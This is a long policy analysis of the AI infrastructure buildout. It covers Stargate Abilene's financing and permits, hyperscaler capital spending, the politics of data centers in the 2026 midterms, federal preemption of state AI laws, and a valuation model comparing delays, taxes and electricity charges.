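# Policy levers for shaping the AI infrastructure buildout

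## What is being built, and where can policy intervene?

AI systems run on specialized chips housed in data centers, which are very large buildings full of servers, with cooling machinery and a heavy electricity supply. Developers need this processing capacity, called compute, to train models and then to run them for customers. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers through repeated calculation over enormous amounts of data. Kuehn and Chawla, in *Behind the Billions*, note that one training cluster can include more than 100,000 chips working together. The AI infrastructure buildout is the construction and equipping of data centers for this work, along with the power supply and chip capacity they need. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, expect companies and governments to put almost $1 trillion into data centers worldwide in 2026.

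The American companies Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google, spend the most on AI infrastructure. The industry calls them hyperscalers because they own very large cloud data centers. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train models near the limit of current capability and rent much of their compute from others. Governments decide whether a site gets a permit, a grid connection or a tax break, and whether a chip may cross a border. Such a policy is a lever if it changes what the people who build, fund or use AI infrastructure can do or want to do.

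### From a chip order to a working model

Stargate is a $500 billion data center program for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, with the cloud provider Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank as partners. Its first site, in Abilene, Texas, has eight buildings and a total capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts. The computers account for 824 megawatts of that, according to *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a timeline that the research organization Epoch AI assembles from satellite images, filings and company statements. Most of the rest goes to cooling.

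In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that Oracle would buy about 400,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for around $40 billion and lease the computing power to OpenAI (Deccan Chronicle's *Oracle To Buy $40 Billion Of Nvidia Chips* carries the Reuters version). Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the finished site at $31.2 billion, less than the reported price of the chips alone, so both figures are rough.

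AI chips depend on very few companies. Nvidia designs its chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. According to Epoch AI, Google and Amazon design their own chips, while Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) mostly use Nvidia's. But TSMC makes Google's and Amazon's chips too. A government with authority over ASML, TSMC or Nvidia can therefore affect projects on several continents, while a county board in Texas cannot.

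Other companies paid for the buildings. The developer Crusoe, formerly a cryptocurrency miner, and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own them and contributed around $5 billion in cash. JPMorgan supplied most of the debt through two loans totaling $9.6 billion, and Oracle agreed to lease the site for 15 years. The original plan was for Oracle to pass the capacity to Microsoft for OpenAI's use, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Crusoe begins construction on second phase of Abilene Texas data center campus*, but the buildings went ahead under a different chain of contracts.

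The land deal predates Stargate. Abilene's development corporation, DCOA (2025), dates its partnership with the landowner, Lancium, to 2021. Lancium brought the land inside the city limits, and the city and Taylor County granted their first tax abatements in over a decade. Lancium later leased part of the campus to Crusoe. Elected local bodies make these decisions. In April 2026, for instance, the Commissioners Court of Haskell County (2026), also in Texas, used Chapter 312 of the state tax code to designate a tax-abatement zone for another Crusoe project.

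The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, a state agency, issues air pollution permits. Crusoe applied in 2024 to build a 360-megawatt gas power plant at the site and received approval six days later, according to *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, an analysis by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects. A neighbor who lives about 500 yards from the plant said in an article The Texas Tribune carried that nobody told her about OpenAI's plans until well after construction had begun. New Mexico's Land Office used the same kind of authority in March 2026 to block a gas pipeline to another Stargate site.

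Crusoe wanted its own power plant because connecting to the grid was slow. A data center normally joins the grid through interconnection, a process of study, approval and construction that the local utility or grid operator runs. In Northern Virginia, the wait had grown from two years to as much as seven. Generating electricity on site, known as behind-the-meter power, avoids some of that wait but depends on another small group of suppliers. The three largest makers of combined-cycle turbines, the type the American grid relies on, did not plan to expand production much, and waiting times reached seven years. Crusoe instead bought 29 smaller turbines derived from jet engines. The Abilene site now draws power from both its gas plant and the Texas grid.

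The gas plant probably didn't save much time overall. Cleanview reports that the first two buildings went up faster than any others it had measured, but that later ones fell behind schedule. Crusoe's chief executive said its data centers cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants but not the chips, compared with a typical $9–11 billion. Meanwhile, Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, passed one gigawatt on grid power in March 2026.

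Oracle delivered the first racks of chips in June 2025. By Epoch AI's timeline, the first building was fully running in late September 2025, sixteen months after land clearing began, and the second in December. Oracle told investors on September 10, 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings. Epoch AI counts the last two as running from November 1, a date it infers from the pace of the earlier buildings.

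OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene, according to its post *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (April 29, 2026). On Epoch AI's timeline, only two of the eight buildings were running by then, a quarter of the eventual capacity, so halting the other six that spring would have been too late to affect that model. The public decisions at Abilene concerned land, taxes, exhaust gases and the grid, while OpenAI chose what to train there.

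### How large the buildout is

Companies report spending on long-lived assets as capital expenditure, or capex, and give investors a forecast for the year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compiles the four hyperscalers' 2026 forecasts as they stood in January and after their late October results.

| Company | Forecast in January 2026 | Forecast in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
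| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) gives a slightly higher total, close to $750 billion. Either figure is an imperfect measure of AI spending, because it includes Amazon's retail business but leaves out companies such as Oracle and Crusoe, and so most of the cost of Abilene. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that the company spent in the third quarter. About 65 percent of Alphabet's technical spending that quarter went to servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. The other 35 percent went to data centers, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years.

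The companies have given few figures for their 2027 spending. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely. Bank of America estimates as much as $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), at which point the companies would spend more cash than they take in and borrow to cover the gap. Some of this spending is already hard to cancel, since Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September.

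The United States had about three-quarters of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, and the European Union had less than 5 percent, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. That leaves about a fifth for China and all other countries. China's largest companies also spend far less than American ones. Kuehn and Chawla cite $53 billion over three years at Alibaba and a reported $23 billion for 2026 at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, though Beijing is reportedly preparing a plan for $295 billion of data centers over five years. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 percent of the computing capacity of the largest American site, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

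The American site in that comparison is Colossus 2, which SpaceXAI owns in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's latest ranking lists it at 1,246 megawatts of power capacity for computers alone, followed by New Carlisle at 1,037, Abilene at 824, Meta's Prometheus at 676 and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta at 636. For scale, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The order at the top is uncertain. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026), updated on November 6, still listed Colossus 2 second, at 946 megawatts, and Epoch AI expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80 percent of the time.

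By Epoch AI's count, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site now under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. However, announced capacity far exceeds what is operating. In April 2026, OpenAI said it had already secured more than the 10 gigawatts it had promised for 2029, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found at most 0.6 gigawatts in operation that month across the program's seven American sites.

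### Four goals that are easy to confuse

People who want governments to act on the buildout have different aims, and a policy that serves one may do nothing for another. Some want to change its pace, or how fast compute comes into operation. Others care about its location, or which country, state or town hosts it. A third aim is to change control, which covers who owns the machines and who may decide what runs on them. A fourth is to change what the machines are used for, such as training a frontier model, answering customers' questions or screening drug candidates.

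Abilene shows that control of a project can change without slowing the buildout. OpenAI cancelled its planned expansion there in March 2026, but Microsoft then took over the adjacent 900 megawatts, giving the expansion a new owner and user. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* projects that Microsoft's chips will be running there in late 2027.

A town that refuses a data center affects where data centers are built, but it may not slow the overall buildout. That depends on leakage, the part of a restricted activity that moves elsewhere instead of stopping. OpenAI says that it and its partners reviewed over 300 proposals from more than 30 states when they picked five further Stargate sites in 2025. With that many alternatives, one refusal probably does little to delay a developer.

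Who owns a data center is also a poor guide to who uses it. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, an older site in Memphis, but Epoch AI lists its competitor Anthropic as the user. American export rules forbid selling the most advanced chips to Chinese companies, but LaC News24 points out that these companies can still use computing power remotely. The same servers can also train a model one month and serve customers the next, so approving a building does very little to determine what it will be used for.

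The goals can conflict even within one proposal. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want to keep the center of the buildout in democratic countries and write that they do not seek to speed up the buildout overall. Their chief remedy is to shorten the time to power, the time from a project's approval until its chips are running, which they estimate at about 24 months in the United States and 42 in Germany. But faster construction in democracies would raise the total pace unless it displaced an equal amount of construction elsewhere.

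### Five ways a lever can work

A government can ban or permit data centers. Lordstown, Ohio, where SoftBank runs a factory for AI servers and Stargate plans a small data center, has banned future data centers. Such a ban can be permanent or a moratorium, which temporarily halts permits or construction.

A government can also raise or lower a price and leave the decision to the company. In July 2026, the city council of Trenton, Ohio, granted the developer Prologis a 75 percent property tax abatement for 15 years on the buildings of a planned 250-megawatt data center, according to WYSU's *Trenton approves 15-year tax abatement for data center* (2026). Earlier that week, residents had petitioned for a different kind of lever, a ban on data centers above 25 megawatts.

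Public money can fund compute directly. The European Commission's AI Gigafactories initiative aims to support large computing clusters across the European Union. It drew 76 nonbinding expressions of interest by June 2025, but a year later the Commission had still not issued its formal call for proposals.

A state can own part of the infrastructure, or of the company that builds it, and share in the decisions and profits. MGX, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, reportedly committed $7 billion to Stargate (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

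A government can attach conditions to something the builder needs, such as a permit, a grid connection or a chip license. Since a year's delay costs an investor more than losing a typical state tax break, builders have reason to accept conditions in exchange for a quick decision. Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a fast-track review open only to data centers that meet certain criteria, including using clean energy, investing in the grid and making commitments on tax.

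## Who gains, who pays, and who can act?

The levers governments use depend on politics. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups often get their way over large ones. If a policy brings a few companies a large gain and costs everyone else a little, each company has good reason to pay for lobbyists, while no single taxpayer has much reason to object.

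For example, the federal government exempted computer equipment from the tariffs of 2025. The exemption cost the budget an estimated $19 billion that year, according to *The Big AI State*, a policy brief by Chen for the research institute Data & Society. That is about $55 for each of some 340 million Americans. Few people will write to Congress about $55, but a company that imports billions of dollars' worth of servers has a strong reason to.

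The pattern does not hold where the harms are concentrated in one place. People who live next to a site get the noise, the exhaust and the construction traffic, and they can fill a council meeting without hiring anyone. Electricity falls in between, because a utility can spread the cost of new plants and lines over all its customers, but each of them sees a bill every month. Data centers used more than 4 percent of American electricity in 2024, and Chen cites a projection that their consumption will more than double by 2030. In 2026, 43 cities voted to restrict data center development, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Harms that are not tied to a place, such as the misuse of a powerful model, do not produce this kind of local opposition.

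### How much growth comes from AI investment

Some of the gains go to people who own no chips. Building data centers adds to economic growth, and politicians like to take credit for growth. In November 2025 President Trump wrote that AI investment was helping to make the American economy the "HOTTEST" in the world. How much AI investment was adding to growth depends on how imports are counted.

Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces. Statisticians add up consumption, investment, government spending and exports, then subtract imports, which are produced elsewhere. If a company buys $4 million of servers made entirely in Mexico, investment and imports both rise by $4 million and GDP stays the same. The most striking claims of 2025 described spending before imports were subtracted. The Harvard economist Jason Furman said that information-processing equipment and software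 accounted for 92 percent of the increase in demand in the first half of the year. J.P. Morgan credited AI-related investment with 1.1 percentage points of growth.

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), by Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga of the Bank of Italy, subtracts imports from the contribution of technology investment. This lowers the first-quarter contribution from more than one percentage point to about 0.3. The paper's annualized figures for the first nine months of the year are as follows.

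| 2025 | GDP growth | Points from technology investment, net of imports | Points from consumer spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | −0.6% | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| April–June | 3.8% | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| July–September | 4.3% | 0.2 | 2.4 |

Carpinelli and colleagues put the average contribution at around 20 percent of growth, though adding up the rounded figures in the table gives about 15 percent. Either way, consumers contributed far more. These numbers may be too low, because statistical agencies may misclassify some AI servers and miss part of the profit that American companies earn on chips made abroad. Technology industries accounted for about 40 percent of growth in the first half of 2025 when measured by each sector's output, but that figure includes a lot of computing work unrelated to AI.

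None of these figures shows how the economy would have done without the buildout. Some of the money and many of the electricians would have gone to other projects, so the loss from a halt would probably be smaller than the buildout's accounting contribution, at least after a while.

The Bank of Italy figures end in September 2025, and spending has grown a lot since. Large technology companies invested more than $275 billion in the first nine months of 2025, while the four hyperscalers alone now forecast $720–740 billion for 2026. Carpinelli and colleagues expected investment to support output in 2026 at least as strongly as before, and revenue from finished data centers to add a comparable amount. Imported chips would again offset part of the investment effect.

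Even the low estimates help explain why governments hesitate to slow construction. A halt cuts spending immediately, while lower power bills or safer technology come later and are harder to credit to anyone. Dependence on this spending also raises the question of who pays if the investments fail. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that progressives in the House introduced a resolution in October 2026 declaring that AI companies should get no bailout if the bubble bursts. Nobody had formally proposed a bailout at that point.

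### Does Washington direct the industry?

Chen argues that the Trump administration actively organizes the AI industry. He thinks the common description of its AI policy as deregulation misses most of what the policy does. He groups the administration's actions under three headings: derisking construction at home, selling American AI infrastructure abroad, and buying stakes in suppliers such as the chipmaker Intel.

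Derisking is public action that makes a private investment safer. In July 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to support large data center projects with loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements, which are commitments to buy a project's output. He also eased environmental reviews and offered federal land. Under the federal AI export program, companies propose packages that run from chips to finished applications, and the government can back the ones it chooses with Export-Import Bank loans or insurance against political risk. Dean Ball, who led the writing of the administration's AI Action Plan, wrote that the program's primary purpose was to get AI data centers built in other countries.

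Chen objects that the public takes on part of the risk without a matching share of the rewards. He wants the government to use the same powers for workers and public services, rather than withdraw.

He also concedes that private capital for data centers is not scarce, that Stargate involved no public funds, and that the sums of public money are so far "modest". These are large concessions to the opposing case, that private investors lead and the government follows. In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) describe a network of financiers and technology companies that are remaking markets and the state to suit themselves. They cite Chen's brief as evidence of federal support for the buildout, but in their account the companies take the initiative. They write that dominant firms secure their position by pushing governments to remove rules, grant subsidies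 or impose costs on challengers.

The timing of events in the United States mostly supports Vertesi and colleagues. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate in January 2025, six months before the executive order on financial support. That October, OpenAI asked the administration to help extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers.

Washington has more control abroad because it decides which countries may buy the best chips. OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi less than a week after the administration agreed to give the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia access to those chips. The White House and Nvidia also influence each other. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive,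 Jensen Huang. When Huang resigned in a scandal in November 2026, Trump and Vice President Vance pressed Nvidia's board to take him back, and it reinstated him 11 days after he left.

Chen is right that the federal government does far more than deregulate, but investors have decided how much to build. Because Washington supplies little of the money, it can't slow the buildout much by withholding funds. It would have to change what investors expect to earn or use its legal authority to stop them.

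### The obsolescing bargain

A government's bargaining position can improve after a project is built. The Harvard economist Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Before a mining company invests, it can choose among several countries, and each offers good terms. Once the mine is dug, the company can't move it. The host government can then raise taxes or renegotiate access to land and power, and the company will put up with a lot before it abandons what it has built. Because investors know this, they may demand higher returns in advance, commit for shorter periods or stay away.

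Data centers fit the theory only in part, because most of the money goes into equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete quickly. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 Nvidia chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the land, building, power supply and cooling. The servers make up about two-thirds of that. Cloud companies quoted $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year to rent an equivalent rack, which costs around $0.2 million a year to operate. At those prices, a rack in constant use pays for itself in under a year, though big customers negotiate discounts and demand could fall.

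A host government has a strong position at first, because running costs are so low that an owner would sooner pay a much higher tax than switch the machines off. But the owner can recover its money quickly, and every few years it has to decide whether to buy new chips for the same building. If the host demands too much, the owner can put the next generation somewhere else. Existing servers, unlike a mine, can also be moved.

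Vernon's argument therefore applies best to the third of the cost that can't be moved. How much that is worth to the host depends on electricity. Where a new grid connection takes years, a company that leaves gives up one it can't easily replace, and other companies may want the site. When OpenAI dropped its expansion at Abilene, Microsoft took the capacity. A town with a good power supply may lose less from a tenant's departure than the tenant suggests.

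Long tax agreements, such as Trenton's 15-year abatement, limit what a host can demand later. The most prominent recent measures have targeted data centers that haven't been built. Texas Governor Greg Abbott said in 2026 that the state would stop issuing new data center permits, and the 43 cities voted on future development. Governments that wait until after construction may have more power over the owner, but by then the neighbors are already living near the data center.

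### Campaign money and the 2026 midterms

The industry tried to influence these decisions through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and says it raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its biggest named donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, and the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the network's aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

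AI money also supports candidates who want stricter regulation, through Public First, which Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei help to fund. Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms, compared with at least $54 million by Leading the Future. Other technology donors spent much more. According to NDTV Profit, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent $166 million and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million.

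The two AI networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who wrote the state's AI regulation law and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him, and he lost the Democratic primary in June. His loss looked like a warning to other lawmakers, but Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores.

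Leading the Future then largely avoided close races. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races, citing Sledge's analysis of federal records for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). This makes the networks' success rates hard to interpret. Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won, but many of them held safe seats. Ten of the 17 candidates Public First backed won. In South Carolina, Leading the Future and a closely linked group spent more than $4 million on Republican Senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

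The industry's opponents did well in November. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, and took six governorships from Republicans. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the winning candidates for governor in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which all have many data centers, had taken a hard line on them. Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott in Texas, dismissed his permit pause as "in name only" and promised a moratorium on data center construction. Musk had spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (2026).

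Data centers probably helped Democrats in some close races, but the polls can't show that they decided the election. In NBC's exit poll, 23 percent of voters called data centers crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent called them a major factor. As many as 76 percent would oppose one in their community. Nazzaro and Frazin report these figures in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, but they also note that voters were more concerned about the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans also opposed a local data center but still voted for Republicans.

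The breadth of the opposition may matter more to whether policy levers get used than its effect on one election. A politician of either party can now oppose a local data center at little political risk, however much Leading the Future spends. Byron Donalds, Florida's Republican governor-elect, came out for state AI regulation after the group had spent over $2 million supporting him.

### What the new Congress can do

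A congressional majority can investigate through subpoenas and hearings, which don't need the president's signature. Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee chairs have promised oversight of AI companies, data centers, Nvidia's chip sales and the industry's ties to the White House. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer promised to investigate the administration and Nvidia's leadership.

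Democrats haven't agreed on who should handle AI policy in the House. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected House speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have reportedly lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions.

Passing a law is much harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have, and Trump can veto what passes. This favors whoever likes the existing rules. Leading the Future can stop a federal safety law without a majority if it has enough allies in the Senate. But the industry faced the same obstacle in 2025 and 2026, when it wanted Congress to override the states.

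### Who may regulate AI?

Federal law can preempt, or displace, state and local law. Technology companies want a single national standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Almost all of that is extra tax revenue from a rise in AI adoption that the association assumes.

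The main attempts at preemption differ in how much they would leave to the states.

| Date | Measure | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium in a budget bill | None: the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | A federal task force challenges them in court; states with "onerous" laws lose some broadband money |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act (draft) | Would override laws on the development of models for three years |
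| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Would bar new state duties on developers in three areas |
| November 2026 | Proposed revision of the FRONTIER Act | Would override only weaker state laws |

An executive order can't repeal a state law. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has made this point against each of the administration's moves, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But pressure may work without a repeal. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from Musk's xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed that developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House called his bill "unfixable" in a letter to the state Senate's majority leader, and the bill died there after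 passing a House committee without dissent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The June draft came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but not state laws on how the models are used, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, objected that it would turn a floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also opposed it.

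In July, the two representatives introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, after the election, Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption," under which the federal rules would be a minimum and states could keep or pass stricter ones. Obernolte had not signed on, and Trahan had not released the full text.

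The industry would gain much less from a floor than from a ceiling, because it would still have to fight in every state instead of winning once in Congress. It has lost some of those state fights, as in Connecticut, where the governor signed a broad AI law over the CCIA's objections. Matt Schruers, the association's president, argues that conflicting rules hurt small companies most and may lead some services to leave a state. Fiefia worries more about delay, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. He would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks and leave matters such as fraud and children's safety to the states.

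These bills have little to do with land or electricity. The FRONTIER Act would preserve state laws that apply to everyone, presumably including ordinary zoning, property tax and utility rules. So even the original version would still let a governor or county board refuse a data center, though it would limit what a state could require of the company that trains a model there.

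## Which levers change an investor's decision most?

Besides approving or refusing a data center, governors and county boards can delay it, tax it or raise its electricity price. Each of these three makes the project worth less to the company building it, and an investor can compare them by calculating how much each reduces the project's discounted value.

Discounting adjusts for money being worth less the later it arrives. An investor who can earn 6 percent a year elsewhere would pay about $94 today for a promise of $100 next year, since $94 invested at 6 percent grows to roughly $100. A promise of $100 in twelve years is worth about $50 today. To value a data center, the investor discounts every future receipt and cost, then subtracts the costs from the receipts. If the result is positive, the project beats the investor's other uses for the money.

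### The Carnegie model

Phillips-Robins and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace applied this method to a hypothetical 100-megawatt data center in ten countries: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Finland, the United Arab Emirates, India, South Korea and Australia. They assume that a hyperscaler builds it with its own cash and fills it with Nvidia GB200 chips. The company runs it for twelve years, buys new chips every four years, and could then sell it for eight times its average annual earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation. The discount rate is 6 percent after inflation.

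Revenue depends on the price of renting chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that each chip rents for $10 an hour, slightly below the cheapest advertised price in May 2026, and is busy 70 percent of the time. At full capacity, the site initially earns almost $200 million a month. Rents fall as newer chips come out, so monthly revenue could drop below $100 million before the company replaces the chips. After all costs, the American site has a discounted value of roughly $10 billion.

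Most of the construction budget goes to equipment that costs about the same everywhere. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts a typical site at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion (68 percent) for computing hardware. Bank of America estimates the hardware share at about 80 percent. Land makes up around 1 percent and permit fees even less. A country therefore can't attract many data centers with cheap land or low wages. India has much lower construction costs than the United States but still ranks behind it in the model.

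Electricity is also a smaller expense than the public debate suggests. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year, with the purchase price spread over the years of use. Electricity accounts for about $590 million of that, or 7 percent, at Epoch's assumed price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The share is higher where power is expensive. The investment firm Bernstein, cited in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, estimates an annual electricity bill of $1.3 billion at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

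### What each change costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues changed one input at a time and recorded how much value the American site lost. The last column shows where the money would go.

| Change | Loss in value | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million | Nobody |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million | Power suppliers, or the public if the rise is a surcharge |
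| State tax incentives end | $338 million | State and local governments |
| 20 percent tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60 percent of it | $172 million | Federal government |
| Bonus depreciation ends | $61 million | Federal government |

The paper rounds the cost of a year's delay to $550 million, or about 5.5 percent of the project's value. Nearly all of that comes from the discount rate. The delay postpones the developer's revenue and its payments, including those for chips, but doesn't eliminate a year's revenue. At a discount rate of 6 percent a year, postponing any stream of money by a year lowers its value by 5.7 percent.

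The cost of delay depends heavily on the builder's cost of capital. A company with a 10 percent annual cost of capital would lose about 9 percent of a project's value from a one-year delay. More companies may soon be in that position, since Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

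Delay would also cost more if the chips had already arrived. A 100-megawatt site holds about $3 billion of hardware at Epoch AI's prices. If the hardware lasts four years, a year in a warehouse wastes a quarter of its useful life, worth about $750 million. Developers mostly avoid this loss today because chips arrive at the end of construction, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect longer supply contracts with fixed delivery dates to make it more common.

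Bonus depreciation is at the bottom of the table because it changes only when a company pays tax. It lets the company deduct the full cost of equipment in the first year instead of over several years.

Customer demand matters more than anything in the table. If revenue is 5 percent higher than expected, the site's value rises by about 8.5 percent, or $850 million. Value rises by a larger percentage than revenue because costs barely change, so most of the extra revenue is profit. An investor who becomes slightly more optimistic about demand can therefore absorb a charge that a state legislature would consider large.

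### Time to power by country

The model's estimates of time to power range from 22 months in the UAE to 42 in Germany, and most of the ten countries fall between 24 and 36 months. The estimate is 24 months for the United States, 34 for the United Kingdom and 40 for South Korea. Each figure is the average for a developer that waits for the grid and one that starts on gas generators. For the United States, those estimates are 30 months with the grid and 18 with gas.

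These estimates involve a lot of judgment. Phillips-Robins and colleagues started with 20 American projects from Epoch AI's database, which averaged 25 months with grid power and 13 without. They added five months to each average, partly because grid queues are getting longer and partly because the database may overrepresent unusually fast projects. They are less confident in the figures for other countries, where they sometimes relied on only a couple of comparable sites.

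The UAE ranks first, and a site there is worth 3.5 percent more than one in the United States, which ranks second. Finland and Canada follow, India is fifth, and Germany is last. The United States would fall to fifth if projects there took a year longer, and would overtake the UAE if they took nine months less.

Speed explains only part of the UAE's lead, since two months are worth a little over 1 percent of the project's value. The rest must come from other differences, such as taxes. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* found that a 100-megawatt site costs about the same to build and run in either country. The comparison left out differences in grid connection times, and nobody had yet built a data center of that size in the UAE.

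The ranking also leaves out the war between the United States and Iran. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a prolonged conflict that brought a year's delay, higher construction costs and expensive war insurance would put the UAE sixth, 7.8 percent behind the United States.

### Would a charge stop the project?

In the model, losses rise in proportion to the electricity price. A year's delay costs as much as a 123 percent price increase, which would take the American price from 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour to nearly 17 cents. A developer would therefore lose less by paying 15 cents than by starting a year later at 7.5 cents.

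Suppose a state ended its tax incentives and added a surcharge that doubled the site's electricity price. Together these changes would cost the developer about $779 million. The project would still be worth about $9.2 billion, so the developer would build there if it had no better site.

Whether the project would move depends on how soon it could open elsewhere. If a neighboring state had an equally good site with no charges and the same opening date, moving would save the full $779 million. But a delay of about 16 months would cost just as much. The first state could therefore keep the project if the developer's next-best site would open more than 16 months later, and would probably lose it if the delay were shorter.

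The charges alone would rarely make a developer drop the project. If the model's figures for a 5 percent change in revenue hold for larger changes, the site would be worth building without the charges unless revenue was about 59 percent below the forecast. With both charges, that threshold falls to about 54 percent. The charges would therefore change the decision only for projects with expected revenue between about 54 and 59 percent below the forecast. This rough calculation suggests that charges would reduce the number of data centers by much only if they were very large or demand was very weak.

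### Selling speed for commitments

A charge transfers value from the developer to someone else. When a state ends a tax exemption, for example, it can spend the extra revenue on schools or give it back to residents. A tariff can raise more revenue than the buyer loses, because the seller absorbs part of it. Higher electricity prices are less certain to help the public, since the money may only cover more expensive fuel.

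A delay destroys value instead, because the developer loses $543 million and the government receives nothing. The delay may still be worth it if officials use the time to find a serious environmental problem, or if the government wants a slower buildout, but not if the office is just slow.

A state could help a developer open a data center sooner and ask for part of the value of the time saved. If the state got the data center running a year sooner and asked the developer to pay $300 million toward new power lines, the developer would still be $243 million better off. Getting the site running about eight months sooner would be enough to make up for the loss of the state's tax incentives.

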